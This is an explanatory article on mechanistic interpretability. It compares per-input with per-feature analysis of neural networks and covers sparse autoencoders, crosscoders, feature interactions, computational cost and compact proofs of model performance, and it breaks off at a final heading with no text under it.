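# Analysing a neural network feature by feature instead of input by input, and checking that the result is representative

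## Describing a network by its inputs or by its features

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training process, rather than a person, adjusts the weights until the network performs well, so nobody knows in advance what procedure they carry out. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out that procedure after training.

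Per-input analysis runs the network on one input after another and records or explains each result. Per-feature analysis starts from a list of properties that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French or a word being a surname. It establishes once what each property does, then combines the results for any input where those properties occur. A per-feature description can be far shorter, but it is riskier because it assumes something about how the properties behave together.

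### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and changes that vector layer by layer until the last layer gives a score to every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, differ from input to input, while the weights are the same for every input.

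Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are the neurons. A common choice for the nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This step and a nonlinear step inside attention cause most of the difficulty in this subject, because without such steps the effects of a network's parts would simply add up.

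Attention and the MLP both add their output to the token's vector and leave what was there in place. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, one layer does this:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

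The running total is the residual stream. Since it is a sum, one can always split it into the contributions of all the earlier parts.

### Why a list of inputs runs out

Per-input analysis can cover every possible input if the network is small enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to name the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Each number is one of 64 tokens, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, and the team could run a network on all of them. They chose sequences of length four because that was the longest length for which this was feasible.

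In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), lead researcher Jason Gross said that the full check takes a minute or a minute and a half. Each additional token multiplies the number of sequences by 64, so at the same speed per sequence, length five would take more than an hour and length eight between thirty and fifty years. Large language models have vocabularies of perhaps 50,000 tokens, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences even at length four.

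Realistic inputs still vary in a great many ways, even after excluding the gibberish that makes up most possible sequences. Any photograph, for example, remains a natural photograph if an arbitrary object enters the frame from any side. Olah discusses the idea of considering only realistic inputs in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an essay of June 2022, and admits to having once been invested in it. Sampling inputs is a good way to estimate average performance, but it is much less reliable for finding a rare kind of input on which the network behaves badly. Filan raises this case as a reason to want more than a sample.

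Olah treats this as an instance of the curse of dimensionality. The volume of a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so no one can understand a function on a high-dimensional space by checking its points one by one. Programmers can still understand programs with just as many possible inputs, because the code is a short description of what happens on all of them. The weights of a network are also a finite description, so it might be possible to understand a network in the same way.

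A reader can't understand a line of code such as *y = x + 5* without knowing what *x* and *y* hold. Someone who reverse-engineers a compiled program has no variable names, and must first divide the computer's memory into variables that can each be understood separately. Without this division, the memory is too high-dimensional to manage. In Olah's analogy, a network's weights correspond to the program's instructions and its activations to the memory. A weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so a person can interpret it only if they know what both activations represent. Reading the weights therefore requires breaking the activations into pieces that make sense separately.

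In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) take the same position. They see no way to understand or enumerate a network's internal states unless these split into independent components. Their argument is about what a short description would need, and it doesn't establish that trained networks have such components. A compiled program has variables because a person wrote it with them, but nobody wrote independent components into a trained network.

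### Features as directions

The usual reason for optimism is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) breaks into two claims.

- **Decomposability:** one can describe the activations in terms of features, and the meaning of each feature does not depend on the values of the others.
- **Linearity:** each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths *f*₁, *f*₂, …, and their directions are *d*₁, *d*₂, …, the activation vector is *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + ….

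Either claim could hold without the other. A direction could stand for "plural" on nouns and "past tense" on verbs, in which case nobody could say what it meant without checking a second feature. The opposite case occurs in real models. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2-small, an early language model, places the days of the week around a circle, and does the same with the months and the years of the twentieth century. A person can still understand the day of the week as a separate feature, but it takes up a plane instead of the line that the simple hypothesis expects.

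Elhage and colleagues give some reasons to expect that networks usually store features linearly. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. Decomposability matters more for feature-by-feature analysis, and they too call it the most important property, because it lets a person reason about a network without holding all of it in mind.

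Features have proved harder to define. In practice, researchers take a working definition from their tools, in which a feature is a direction in the activations that a learned dictionary has found, active on some inputs and meant to stand for one property. Its activation strength measures how strongly it is present at one token of one input. The direction may not match a real property of the network, since the dictionary gives an estimate and nobody has the true list of features to compare it with. Broader and narrower definitions have problems of their own. If any function of the input counts, "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. Restricting features to properties that people recognise would leave out anything a network has discovered that people have not.

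### More features than dimensions

Some neurons correspond to a single feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they become active for several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron, in a small language model, that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, so the extra features must overlap with others. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) links superposition to the linear representation hypothesis by pointing out that a model must be using superposition if it represents more concepts linearly than it has dimensions.

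Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones, each in its own dimension, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

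Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. So if one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives 0.31 even when the neighbour is absent. This false reading is called interference. A ReLU with a small negative offset can remove it, but the offset also lowers the true readings by the same amount. If both neighbours of an absent feature are present, the false reading rises to 0.62 and the offset no longer removes all of it. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

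The trade-off improves greatly with more dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are *almost* at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a version of this for features that must be read back by a linear map. If at most *k* of *m* features are active at a time, a number of neurons proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough. For a fixed *k*, the number of features that fit therefore grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The paper also proves a lower bound not far below this number of neurons, so the dependence on *k* is a real constraint.

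Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that features at right angles to each other, with no overlap, still produce polysemantic neurons if they are rotated away from the neurons. In either case, researchers cannot read the features off the neurons and have to find the features' directions.

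### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders

Researchers look for the directions by training a second, simpler network, the dictionary, on the activations of the first. Three types matter here, and one pair of formulas covers them all. Let *a*ˡ be the activations at place *l* in the network. The encoder turns the activations at the places the dictionary reads, the set *R*, into a list *f* of activation strengths. The decoder turns that list into a prediction for each place *m* that the dictionary writes to:

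$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l \in R} W^{l}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{m} = W^{m}_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^{m}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of the matrix *W*ᵐ_dec is the direction of one feature at place *m*. The vectors *b* are constant offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between the prediction and the real activations, plus a penalty for using many features at once, so only a few entries of *f* are nonzero on any given token. Some newer dictionaries replace the ReLU with a function that keeps only the largest entries, or only those above a learned threshold.

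| Dictionary | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | one place in the network | the same place |
| Transcoder | the input of one MLP layer | the output of that MLP layer |
| Crosscoder | many layers at once | the same layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | one layer for each feature | that layer and later ones |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the input of one MLP layer for each feature | the outputs of that MLP layer and later ones |

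A sparse autoencoder identifies the features present at one point in the network, but not how they arose or what happens to them next. Tracing them through an MLP layer is awkward because, as Dunefsky and colleagues note, a typical feature is spread over a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP layer with a much wider layer in which few units are active. Its cross-layer version is the basis of attribution graphs, diagrams of the features that contributed to one output.

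These dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features for Google's Gemma 3 models. They aimed for between 10 and 150 of these features to be active at a token.

Some evidence suggests that features stand for single properties. In a blind comparison of 50 random transcoder features and 50 random sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from the same layer of a language model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. However, they judged each feature by the texts on which it was most active, and a feature can follow a clear pattern there but not where it is less active. More worryingly, Shi and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions barely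 moved from their random starting points during training do nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the network itself uses the feature.

### Why share one set of features across layers

In Gross's simple description to Filan, a crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on one long vector, made by stacking the residual-stream vectors from all layers. The idea comes from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gives an example of how a crosscoder can shorten the list of features. Suppose two features are present over five successive layers, and the network combines them into a third that is present for the last three. A separate autoencoder for each layer would give a total of 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, joined by many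 arrows, most of which show only that a feature persists, whereas an ideal crosscoder would list three features.

If each layer has its own dictionary, a per-feature account of a whole network also needs a rule that turns the list of features at layer 5 into the list at layer 6, and that rule is the computation we set out to explain. A crosscoder instead has a single list of feature strengths for each token, which it uses to predict the activations at every layer. We can then take a feature at one layer, apply the next layer's real weights to it, and compare the result with the crosscoder's version of that feature at the next layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (Manning-Coe et al., 2026) calls the single set of features essential to its method, which bounds the error of a per-feature account layer by layer.

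Sharing features across layers has drawbacks. On an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder did substantially better than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, but needed about twice the training computation to reach the same loss. They also found that a feature's direction often drifts from layer to layer. A crosscoder counts directions in different layers as one feature because they are active on the same inputs, so it doesn't show whether the network carries the feature forward or computes it again. They warn that a causal explanation based on these shared features probably differs from what the model does.

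### Three features in one sentence

In an invented example, a small network scores restaurant reviews, with positive numbers for favourable ones. For the sentence "The soup was not good", three features are active at the last token, one for food, one for praise and one for negation.

In per-input analysis, one runs the network on a sentence and gets a score of, say, −2, which is exact for that sentence. To find out which of the three features mattered, one can set each to zero in turn, which takes three more runs, or try all eight combinations. The results apply only to this sentence about the soup, so analysing "The bread was good" requires running the network again.

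Dunefsky and colleagues make the same complaint, using a feature for Polish surnames as an example. An experiment on one input may show that this feature activates a later feature, but it cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature sometimes stays off when a Polish surname is present.

Per-feature analysis has to establish when each feature is active and how it affects later layers, both of which Bricken and colleagues list among their conditions for a useful decomposition. Suppose that, on their own and at their usual strengths, the food feature adds 0.2 to the score, the praise feature adds 3, and the negation feature subtracts 0.5. Anyone who knows that "The bread was good" contains food and praise can then predict a score of 3.2 without running the network on it. They can also make statements about all inputs of a kind, for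 instance that inputs containing only food and negation never get a favourable score at these strengths. Elhage and colleagues value the method because it allows such general statements. A complete list of features would act as a "universal quantifier" over the network's behaviour, and might let someone show that the network contains no mechanism of a certain kind.

The work saved by describing features instead of inputs grows quickly with the size of the dictionary. There are about 11.4 billion ways to choose three features from 4,096, but only 4,096 features to describe.

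For "The bread was not good", adding up the three effects gives 0.2 + 3 − 0.5 = 2.7, a warm recommendation. The total is wrong even though each description is correct about its own feature. Decomposability does not help, because it concerns what features mean, and the praise feature still means praise next to a negation. Adding up the *effects* also assumes that the network's nonlinear steps treat a sum of features roughly as they would treat each one separately. The sum would come out right if a different dictionary had a single feature for "not good", but a list of features doesn't show which combinations need such an entry. Filan asks Gross whether the analysis feature by feature is representative of the analysis data point by data point. The answer depends on when a description worked out for one feature alone still holds if other features are present.

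## What counts as an interaction between features

The assumption about nonlinear steps that failed for "The bread was not good" is called the *linear interaction assumption*. For a ReLU, it requires the ReLU of a sum of contributions to be close to the sum of their ReLUs.

The linear interaction assumption differs from the linear representation hypothesis, which is only about how features are stored. A network that uses the area of a circle could store the area along a direction, as the hypothesis predicts, or it could store only the radius and compute the area when a later step uses it. If a network doesn't store its features linearly, a dictionary should have a high reconstruction error. But reconstruction error won't reveal a failure of the linear interaction assumption, because a dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still leave out how one set of features led to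 the next.

Suppose a model correctly continues "The first letter of January is" with "J". It predicts this from its vector at the last token, "is". Before the relevant attention step, that vector contains nothing about the letter J, because that information is at the token "January". A crosscoder can accurately record the change as a "J" feature at the last token, with a direction of zero length in the layers before the attention step and a clear direction in the layers after it. But this records only that "J" arrived. It arrived because features at "is" that mark a request for a first letter matched features at "January", and neither group would have brought it there alone.

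*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) makes the same point about sparse autoencoders. Because the decoder is linear, the features' contributions to a reconstructed activation add up exactly, but their effects on the rest of the network need not.

### The two-by-two difference

Let *F* be any number that the network computes, such as a neuron's output or the final score, as a function of which features are present. The interaction between features A and B is

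$$F(\text{A and B}) - F(\text{A only}) - F(\text{B only}) + F(\text{neither}).$$

The last term is needed because *F*(A only) and *F*(B only) both include the network's output with neither feature present, so subtracting both removes that baseline once too often. The formula also equals the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. If the interaction is zero, a description of A worked out without B still holds when B is present.

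If the food feature in the restaurant example is always present and simply adds its 0.2, the score is 0.2 with neither praise nor negation, 3.2 with praise alone, −0.3 with negation alone and −2 with both. The interaction between praise and negation is −2 − 3.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = −4.7, which equals the real score of −2 minus the predicted 2.7.

Trained sentiment models show the same pattern. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) compared two of them on the sentence "this movie was not bad", using a measure of interaction closely related to the two-by-two difference. A pretrained transformer rated the sentence positive with 98.2% confidence, and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6% confidence, and mostly had negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In this older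 literature, a "feature" is a piece of the input (here, a word) rather than a learned direction, but the definition of an interaction is the same.

The same paper has a more extreme case, a network that computes exclusive-or. Its output is a high value, *h*, if exactly one of two features is on, and zero otherwise. The interaction is 0 − *h* − *h* + 0 = −2*h*. A standard method that scores one feature at a time gave both features zero when both were off and when both were on, so its scores were the same for an input where nothing happens and one where two large effects cancel.

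To apply the definition to learned features, we have to decide what it means for a feature to be "absent". Ma and colleagues subtract the feature's contribution from the real activation and leave everything else in place, including the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild. One could instead rebuild the activation from the chosen features alone, but then even with every feature present, the network would be running on the dictionary's approximation rather than its own activation.

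### One ReLU neuron

A single neuron is enough to show where interactions come from. Suppose features A and B contribute *a* and *b* to its input, and the neuron adds a constant, its bias.

| Bias | *a*, *b* | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 3, −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 | −3, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
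| 2 | −2, −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Without a bias, the rule is simple:

$$\text{ReLU}(a+b) - \text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(b) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ and } b \text{ have the same sign} \\ -\min(|a|, |b|) & \text{if they have opposite signs} \end{cases}$$

Opposite signs matter because B's contribution of −1 can reduce the output only if A has raised it above zero.

A bias lets contributions of the same sign interact. With a bias of −1.5, one contribution of 1 is not enough to activate the neuron, but two together are, so the neuron computes a soft logical AND. In the last row, either feature alone can switch the neuron off, so adding the second has no further effect.

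The interaction at a ReLU is never larger in size than the smaller of the two contributions, whatever the bias. Adding B moves the neuron's output by an amount between zero and *b*, both with A and without it, so the two shifts can't differ by more than the size of *b*. The same holds with A and B swapped. The interaction metric in *Interactions between crosscoder features*, which a later section derives, is essentially this upper limit multiplied by a scaling factor. It is therefore nonzero for contributions of 3 and 1, although the exact difference is zero.

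That paper also works through the exact difference for two features, but omits the bias on the grounds that it contributes equally to all features. This gives the wrong answer for the soft AND, where contributions of 1 and 1 don't interact without the bias. The paper's experiments with exact differences do include the bias.

A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and every zero in the table occurs because all four cases fall on the same piece, so the effects add up. Ma and colleagues prove more generally that the interaction is exactly zero if everything after the dictionary behaves as a linear map plus a constant over the activations tested. Interactions appear when adding or removing a feature moves a neuron across its threshold, or when some other nonlinear step departs from a straight line.

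This also makes them easy to miss. A common way to look for interactions is to take second derivatives of the output at the actual input, which doesn't detect them in a ReLU network. Janizek and colleagues point out that such a network is made of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. With contributions of 3 and −1, the neuron's input is 2, and the function is linear around 2, yet the interaction is −1. They replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation and add up the curvature along the whole path from a baseline to the input.

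Two features can interact at a neuron without interacting in the layer's output. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(*x*), another computes ReLU(−*x*), and the layer outputs the first minus the second, which always equals *x*. If the two features contribute 3 and −1 to *x*, their interaction is −1 at both neurons but 0 in the layer's output. So a claim that two features interact is incomplete unless it specifies which output they interact in.

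### More than two features

Tens of features are usually active at once, and the interaction between two of them can depend on the rest. In the earlier soft AND example, A and B each contribute 1 to the neuron's input, and the bias is −1.5. If a third feature, C, adds 2, the input is above the threshold whether A and B are on or off, and the interaction between them drops from 0.5 to zero. A single score for a pair therefore has to be an average over the possible combinations of other active features.

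Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, take their averaging rule from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Put all *n* features in a random order. For features *i* and *j*, compute the two-by-two difference against a background of those features that come before both of them. The Shapley-Taylor index of order two is the average of this difference over all orders. It has a closed formula, in which *N* is the set of all features and *T* a possible background:

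$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}} \Big[ F(T \cup \{i,j\}) - F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T \cup \{j\}) + F(T) \Big]$$

The index assigns each single feature the effect it has when no other feature is present, *F*({*i*}) − *F*(∅). If there are only two features, the only possible background for the pair is the empty set, which has weight (2/2) × 1 = 1, so the pair's index equals the two-by-two difference.

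With three features, the empty background has weight 2/3 and the background containing the third feature has weight 1/3. For the neuron with contributions 1, 1 and 2, the pair A and B scores 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. The same calculation gives 5/6 for each of the two pairs that include C. On their own, A and B have no effect and C has an effect of 0.5. The pair scores and individual effects add up to 2.5, the neuron's output with all three features present. Dhamdhere and colleagues required their index to add up exactly to the total in this way, among other properties.

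The sum over *T* is hard to compute exactly. Every subset of the features has a nonzero weight in the formula, and for an arbitrary function, we can't infer the output on one subset from the outputs on the others, so an exact calculation needs 2ⁿ outputs. With 20 active features, this is about a million for a single token. With 150, the top of the range that the Gemma Scope 2 team aimed for, it is about 10⁴⁵. In practice, people either sample random orders or first pick out a few influential features and apply the formula to those.

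Stopping at pairs causes a different problem, which is that higher-order interactions get reported as pairwise ones. Suppose the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *c* *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, where each *x* is 1 if its feature is present and 0 otherwise. Two features interact only when the third is present, so the interaction is purely three-way. The order-two index has no entry for it and gives *c*/3 to each pair. The total is still right, but the scores look the same as those for a network with three separate pairwise interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues give a starker example, the majority function, which outputs 1 if at least half of its features are present. With ten features, all 45 pairs score 1/45, and you can't tell from these scores that the output depends only on how many features are present.

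Going to order three would isolate the three-way term but make the list much longer. The averaging rule is also a choice. Ma and colleagues weight every background equally, which would make the average difference for each pair *c*/2 instead of *c*/3, and they keep higher-order effects in a separate remainder.

### Similarity, co-occurrence and curvature

Researchers often have quick ways to find features that seem related, and it is tempting to treat the results as interactions.

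High cosine similarity between two features' directions doesn't show that the features interact. Nearly parallel directions push almost every neuron the same way, and without a bias, contributions of the same sign don't interact. For example, features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" could point in nearly the same direction, never be active at the same token, and contribute 3 and 2.9 to a neuron without interacting. When *Interactions between crosscoder features* ranked pairs by cosine similarity, the top pairs were mostly near-duplicates, active on the same tokens with nearly the same meaning. Ranking by the interaction metric instead brought up pairs that contribute to the same neurons but can mean quite different things.

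Features can occur together often without interacting, because co-occurrence is a property of the data. In a collection of French recipes, a feature for French and one for cooking would be active together all the time. If their directions are at right angles and they contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron without a bias, their effects add up exactly, however often both are active. A more worrying case is two features that never occur together in the data but may interact strongly, because no amount of ordinary text would reveal the interaction. An attacker could look for such pairs and write an input that activates both.

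A feature can also have a nonlinear effect on its own. In a neuron with a bias of −1.5, a feature that contributes 1 produces no output, but at three times the strength it produces an output of 1.5. Per-feature analysis can still describe this effect, using a curve instead of a single number. The proof method in *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives each feature its own function of its own strength, which can have any shape, and only what these functions do not account for counts as interaction. Janizek and colleagues likewise separate a feature's effect on its own from its effects in pairs.

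Two features can interact without any of these. Suppose their directions are at right angles, they never appear together in the data, and they contribute 3 and −1 per unit of strength to a neuron without a bias. Because strengths are never negative, the neuron's response to the first feature alone is a straight line, and its response to the second alone is always zero. If both features have strength 1, their interaction is −1.

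### Is "Starbucks" one feature or two?

All of these calculations took the list of features as given. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) questions the list itself, using the word "Starbucks" as an example. It argues that an ordinary sparse autoencoder has two unsatisfactory ways to represent the word. It can use a single Starbucks feature, which hides any connection with the parts of the word, or it can activate a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, which doesn't distinguish "Starbucks" from a text that happens to mention both a star and coffee.

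Their alternative keeps the usual encoder and adds products of activation strengths to the decoder. With *f*ᵢ for the strength of feature *i*, the reconstruction is roughly

$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, d_{ij} + \text{a similar sum over triples}.$$

The vector *d*ᵢⱼ is an extra direction that appears only when features *i* and *j* are both active. For "star" and "coffee", it can stand for the brand. If *F* is the reconstruction itself, the two-by-two difference is always zero for an ordinary autoencoder, because its decoder only adds. In PolySAE, the product terms make it nonzero. (The terms with *i* = *j* are squares of one strength, so they describe a feature's own curve and not an interaction.)

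Koromilas and colleagues checked that these terms don't merely record which features appear together. The learned interaction weights had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features co-occurred, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary autoencoder's features. Covariance is itself largely a measure of co-occurrence, so the low correlation is more informative than the contrast between the two. It doesn't show that the network *computes* "Starbucks" from "star" and "coffee", though, because the product terms describe how activations at one place in the network break down into parts, not how the network produced them.

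They also concede that a large enough dictionary can hold word parts, words and whole phrases side by side, and that this works well for reconstruction, but they object that it leaves the compounds unexplained. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give a reason to expect compounds in large dictionaries. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so only one is active per input. Training penalises active features, so it favours the nine, even though they contain no new information.

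Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds in a real model, GPT-2-small, by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of an autoencoder for that model. The second autoencoder split the direction for "Einstein" into parts that include science, famous people and Germany. On a sample of 1,000 features, a language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

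These decompositions are sums, which seems to count against the view of Koromilas and colleagues that a compound needs something its parts don't supply. But the sums account for only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The rest might be the part of "Einstein" that no combination of science, fame and Germany can provide, or it might just be error, since the second dictionary had only 2,304 entries and used about four of them per feature.

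The interaction between features depends on the dictionary, even when the network is the same. For example, blue and square might each contribute 1 to a neuron with a bias of −1.5. With the six-feature dictionary, blue or square alone gives 0 and both together give 0.5, so there is an interaction of 0.5. With the nine-feature dictionary, a single "blue square" feature contributes 2. The output is still 0.5, but it is now the effect of one feature, so there is no interaction.

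Removing interactions like this makes the list of features longer. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, it would take 10,000 compound features to replace 200 simple ones, but the purpose of describing features was to have less to describe. There may also be intermediate choices. Koromilas and colleagues use a passage about beer and espresso for "Starbucks", and on it the ordinary autoencoder activated a feature for words like "Apple" and "Google". "Well-known company" plus "coffee" is a reasonable description of Starbucks and needs no product term, although they treat this result as a failure.

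The choice of dictionary still isn't arbitrary. Ma and colleagues took the most active features at a token and replaced them with random mixtures that span the same space and have the same sum, so that only the division into parts changed. They then switched parts on and off, and measured how much of the variation in the model's behaviour the best sum of separate effects left unexplained. The learned features left less unexplained than the random mixtures in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the learned features typically left about 2% and the random mixtures about 12%. Learned features are therefore closer to independent than an arbitrary division of the same activations. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, since nobody would propose them as an explanation, and beating them doesn't settle whether "Starbucks" should be one entry or two.

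## What each analysis costs and how tight a guarantee it buys

Per-feature analysis saves work only if it requires fewer checks than there are inputs to run. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a crosscoder with 1,536 features. If about 20 of them are active at a typical token, one could check any of the following.

| What to check | How many |
|---|---|
| Single features | 1,536 |
| Pairs of features | 1,178,880 |
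| Triples of features | 602,800,640 |
| Pairs active together at one token | 190 |
| Subsets of the features active at one token | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |

A computer can easily handle the single features and the pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million features on one of Anthropic's language models. Those features form about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs, counting A's effect on B separately from B's effect on A. Large language models typically learn from trillions or tens of trillions of tokens, so a complete table of pairs could have far more entries than the training data has tokens.

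### When pairs cost more than inputs

Let *T* be the number of tokens in a dataset and *F* the cost of running the network on one of them. Running the network on the whole dataset costs *TF*. Now take a crosscoder with *n* features, *k* of them active at each token, and a vocabulary of *v* tokens. Checking the network through the crosscoder's features costs roughly

$$T k v + n^2 F.$$

The first term covers the work done on the data. The check still visits every token, but only to turn the *k* active features into scores for the *v* possible next tokens. The second term covers the work done on the network, which is to bound the interaction between each ordered pair of features. Each pair takes about as much compute as one run of the network. Describing any interactions too strong for such a crude bound takes additional compute, and nobody has a general estimate of how much.

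With 20 active features and a vocabulary of 50,000, *kv* is a million operations, which is small next to *F* for a network with billions of weights. Which analysis takes less computation therefore depends on whether *n*² or *T* is smaller. For 1,536 features, *n*² is about 2.4 million, so if the dataset has more tokens than that, checking all pairs takes less computation than running the inputs. For 34 million features, the dataset would need more than 10¹⁵ tokens.

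Checking each pair once and reusing the result wherever the pair occurs saves compute. With 190 active pairs at each token and one run per pair, checking pairs every time they come up in the data would take 190 times as much compute as running the network.

If features didn't interact at all, the second term would shrink from *n*²*F* to *nF*, or 34 million runs for the large dictionary. If each feature interacted with 100 others, it would be 3.4 billion runs, still far below 10¹⁵. Sparse interactions therefore matter as much as sparse features. But they help only if there is a way to rule out the pairs that don't interact in bulk, with little compute, because testing each pair separately would again take on the order of *n*² tests.

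### Finding a description and checking it

The formula covers only the work of checking an existing description. It leaves out training the crosscoder, running its encoder over the dataset, and any work people do to understand the features. Leaving these out is legitimate because the check doesn't rely on the description being right. If the encoder's feature strengths are wrong, the bound is looser but still valid.

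Finding a good description can be much harder than checking one. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied the search for a smallest set of input variables that determines a model's answer, whatever values the other variables take. A local set determines the answer on one given input, and a global set does so on every input. For neural networks, local sets are harder to find than global ones, under standard assumptions of complexity theory. The reverse is true for linear models.

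The smallest global set is easier to find than the smallest set for a single input because it is unique. It contains exactly the variables that can ever change the output, so one can test the variables one at a time. On a single input, several different small sets may each be enough, and finding the smallest means searching through combinations. The global problem is still hard, because even showing that one variable never matters is intractable for an arbitrary network.

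Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour. They found many versions of the problem intractable for MLPs, including some that require only an approximate answer. These results concern the hardest possible networks, and trained networks could be much easier. But they are a good reason to consider the two costs separately, and to ask how useful a description is once it has been found.

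### Proofs measured by their running time

A compact proof establishes a bound on a network's performance and takes less computation to check than running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues' version proves that the network's average score, such as its accuracy, is at least some number *b*.

The proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument, written once, that this number never exceeds the true score, whatever the weights. Running the program on a particular network gives a lower bound on that network's score. The record of the run is much longer than the argument, so the running time is a good measure of the proof's length.

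*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) calls the program a verifier. Its verifier also takes an interpretation as input, such as a label for each neuron. The bound has to be valid even if the interpretation is false, since otherwise someone could raise the bound by inventing an interpretation.

Two trivial verifiers require no understanding of the network. One immediately returns zero, a lower bound on accuracy that is correct for any network but vacuous. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, which takes a great deal of time. A useful interpretation should make possible a verifier that gives a tighter bound than the first and takes less time than the second.

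No interpretation covers everything in a network, so the verifier needs a rule for handling the rest. Researchers commonly test an interpretation by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the network's activity. For example, they might set the unexplained parts to zero or to their average and check that the network still works. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a *pessimal* ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to whatever values would hurt performance most.

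For example, suppose that on some input, the parts of a network that we understand give the right answer a lead of 5 points over every other answer. If we can prove that the remaining parts shift the lead by at most 3 points, the network must be right, and we can count this input as correct. If we can only prove that they shift it by at most 6, we have to count the input as wrong, even if the real shift is 0.1. The interpretation would pass an ordinary ablation test in both cases.

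### The largest of four numbers

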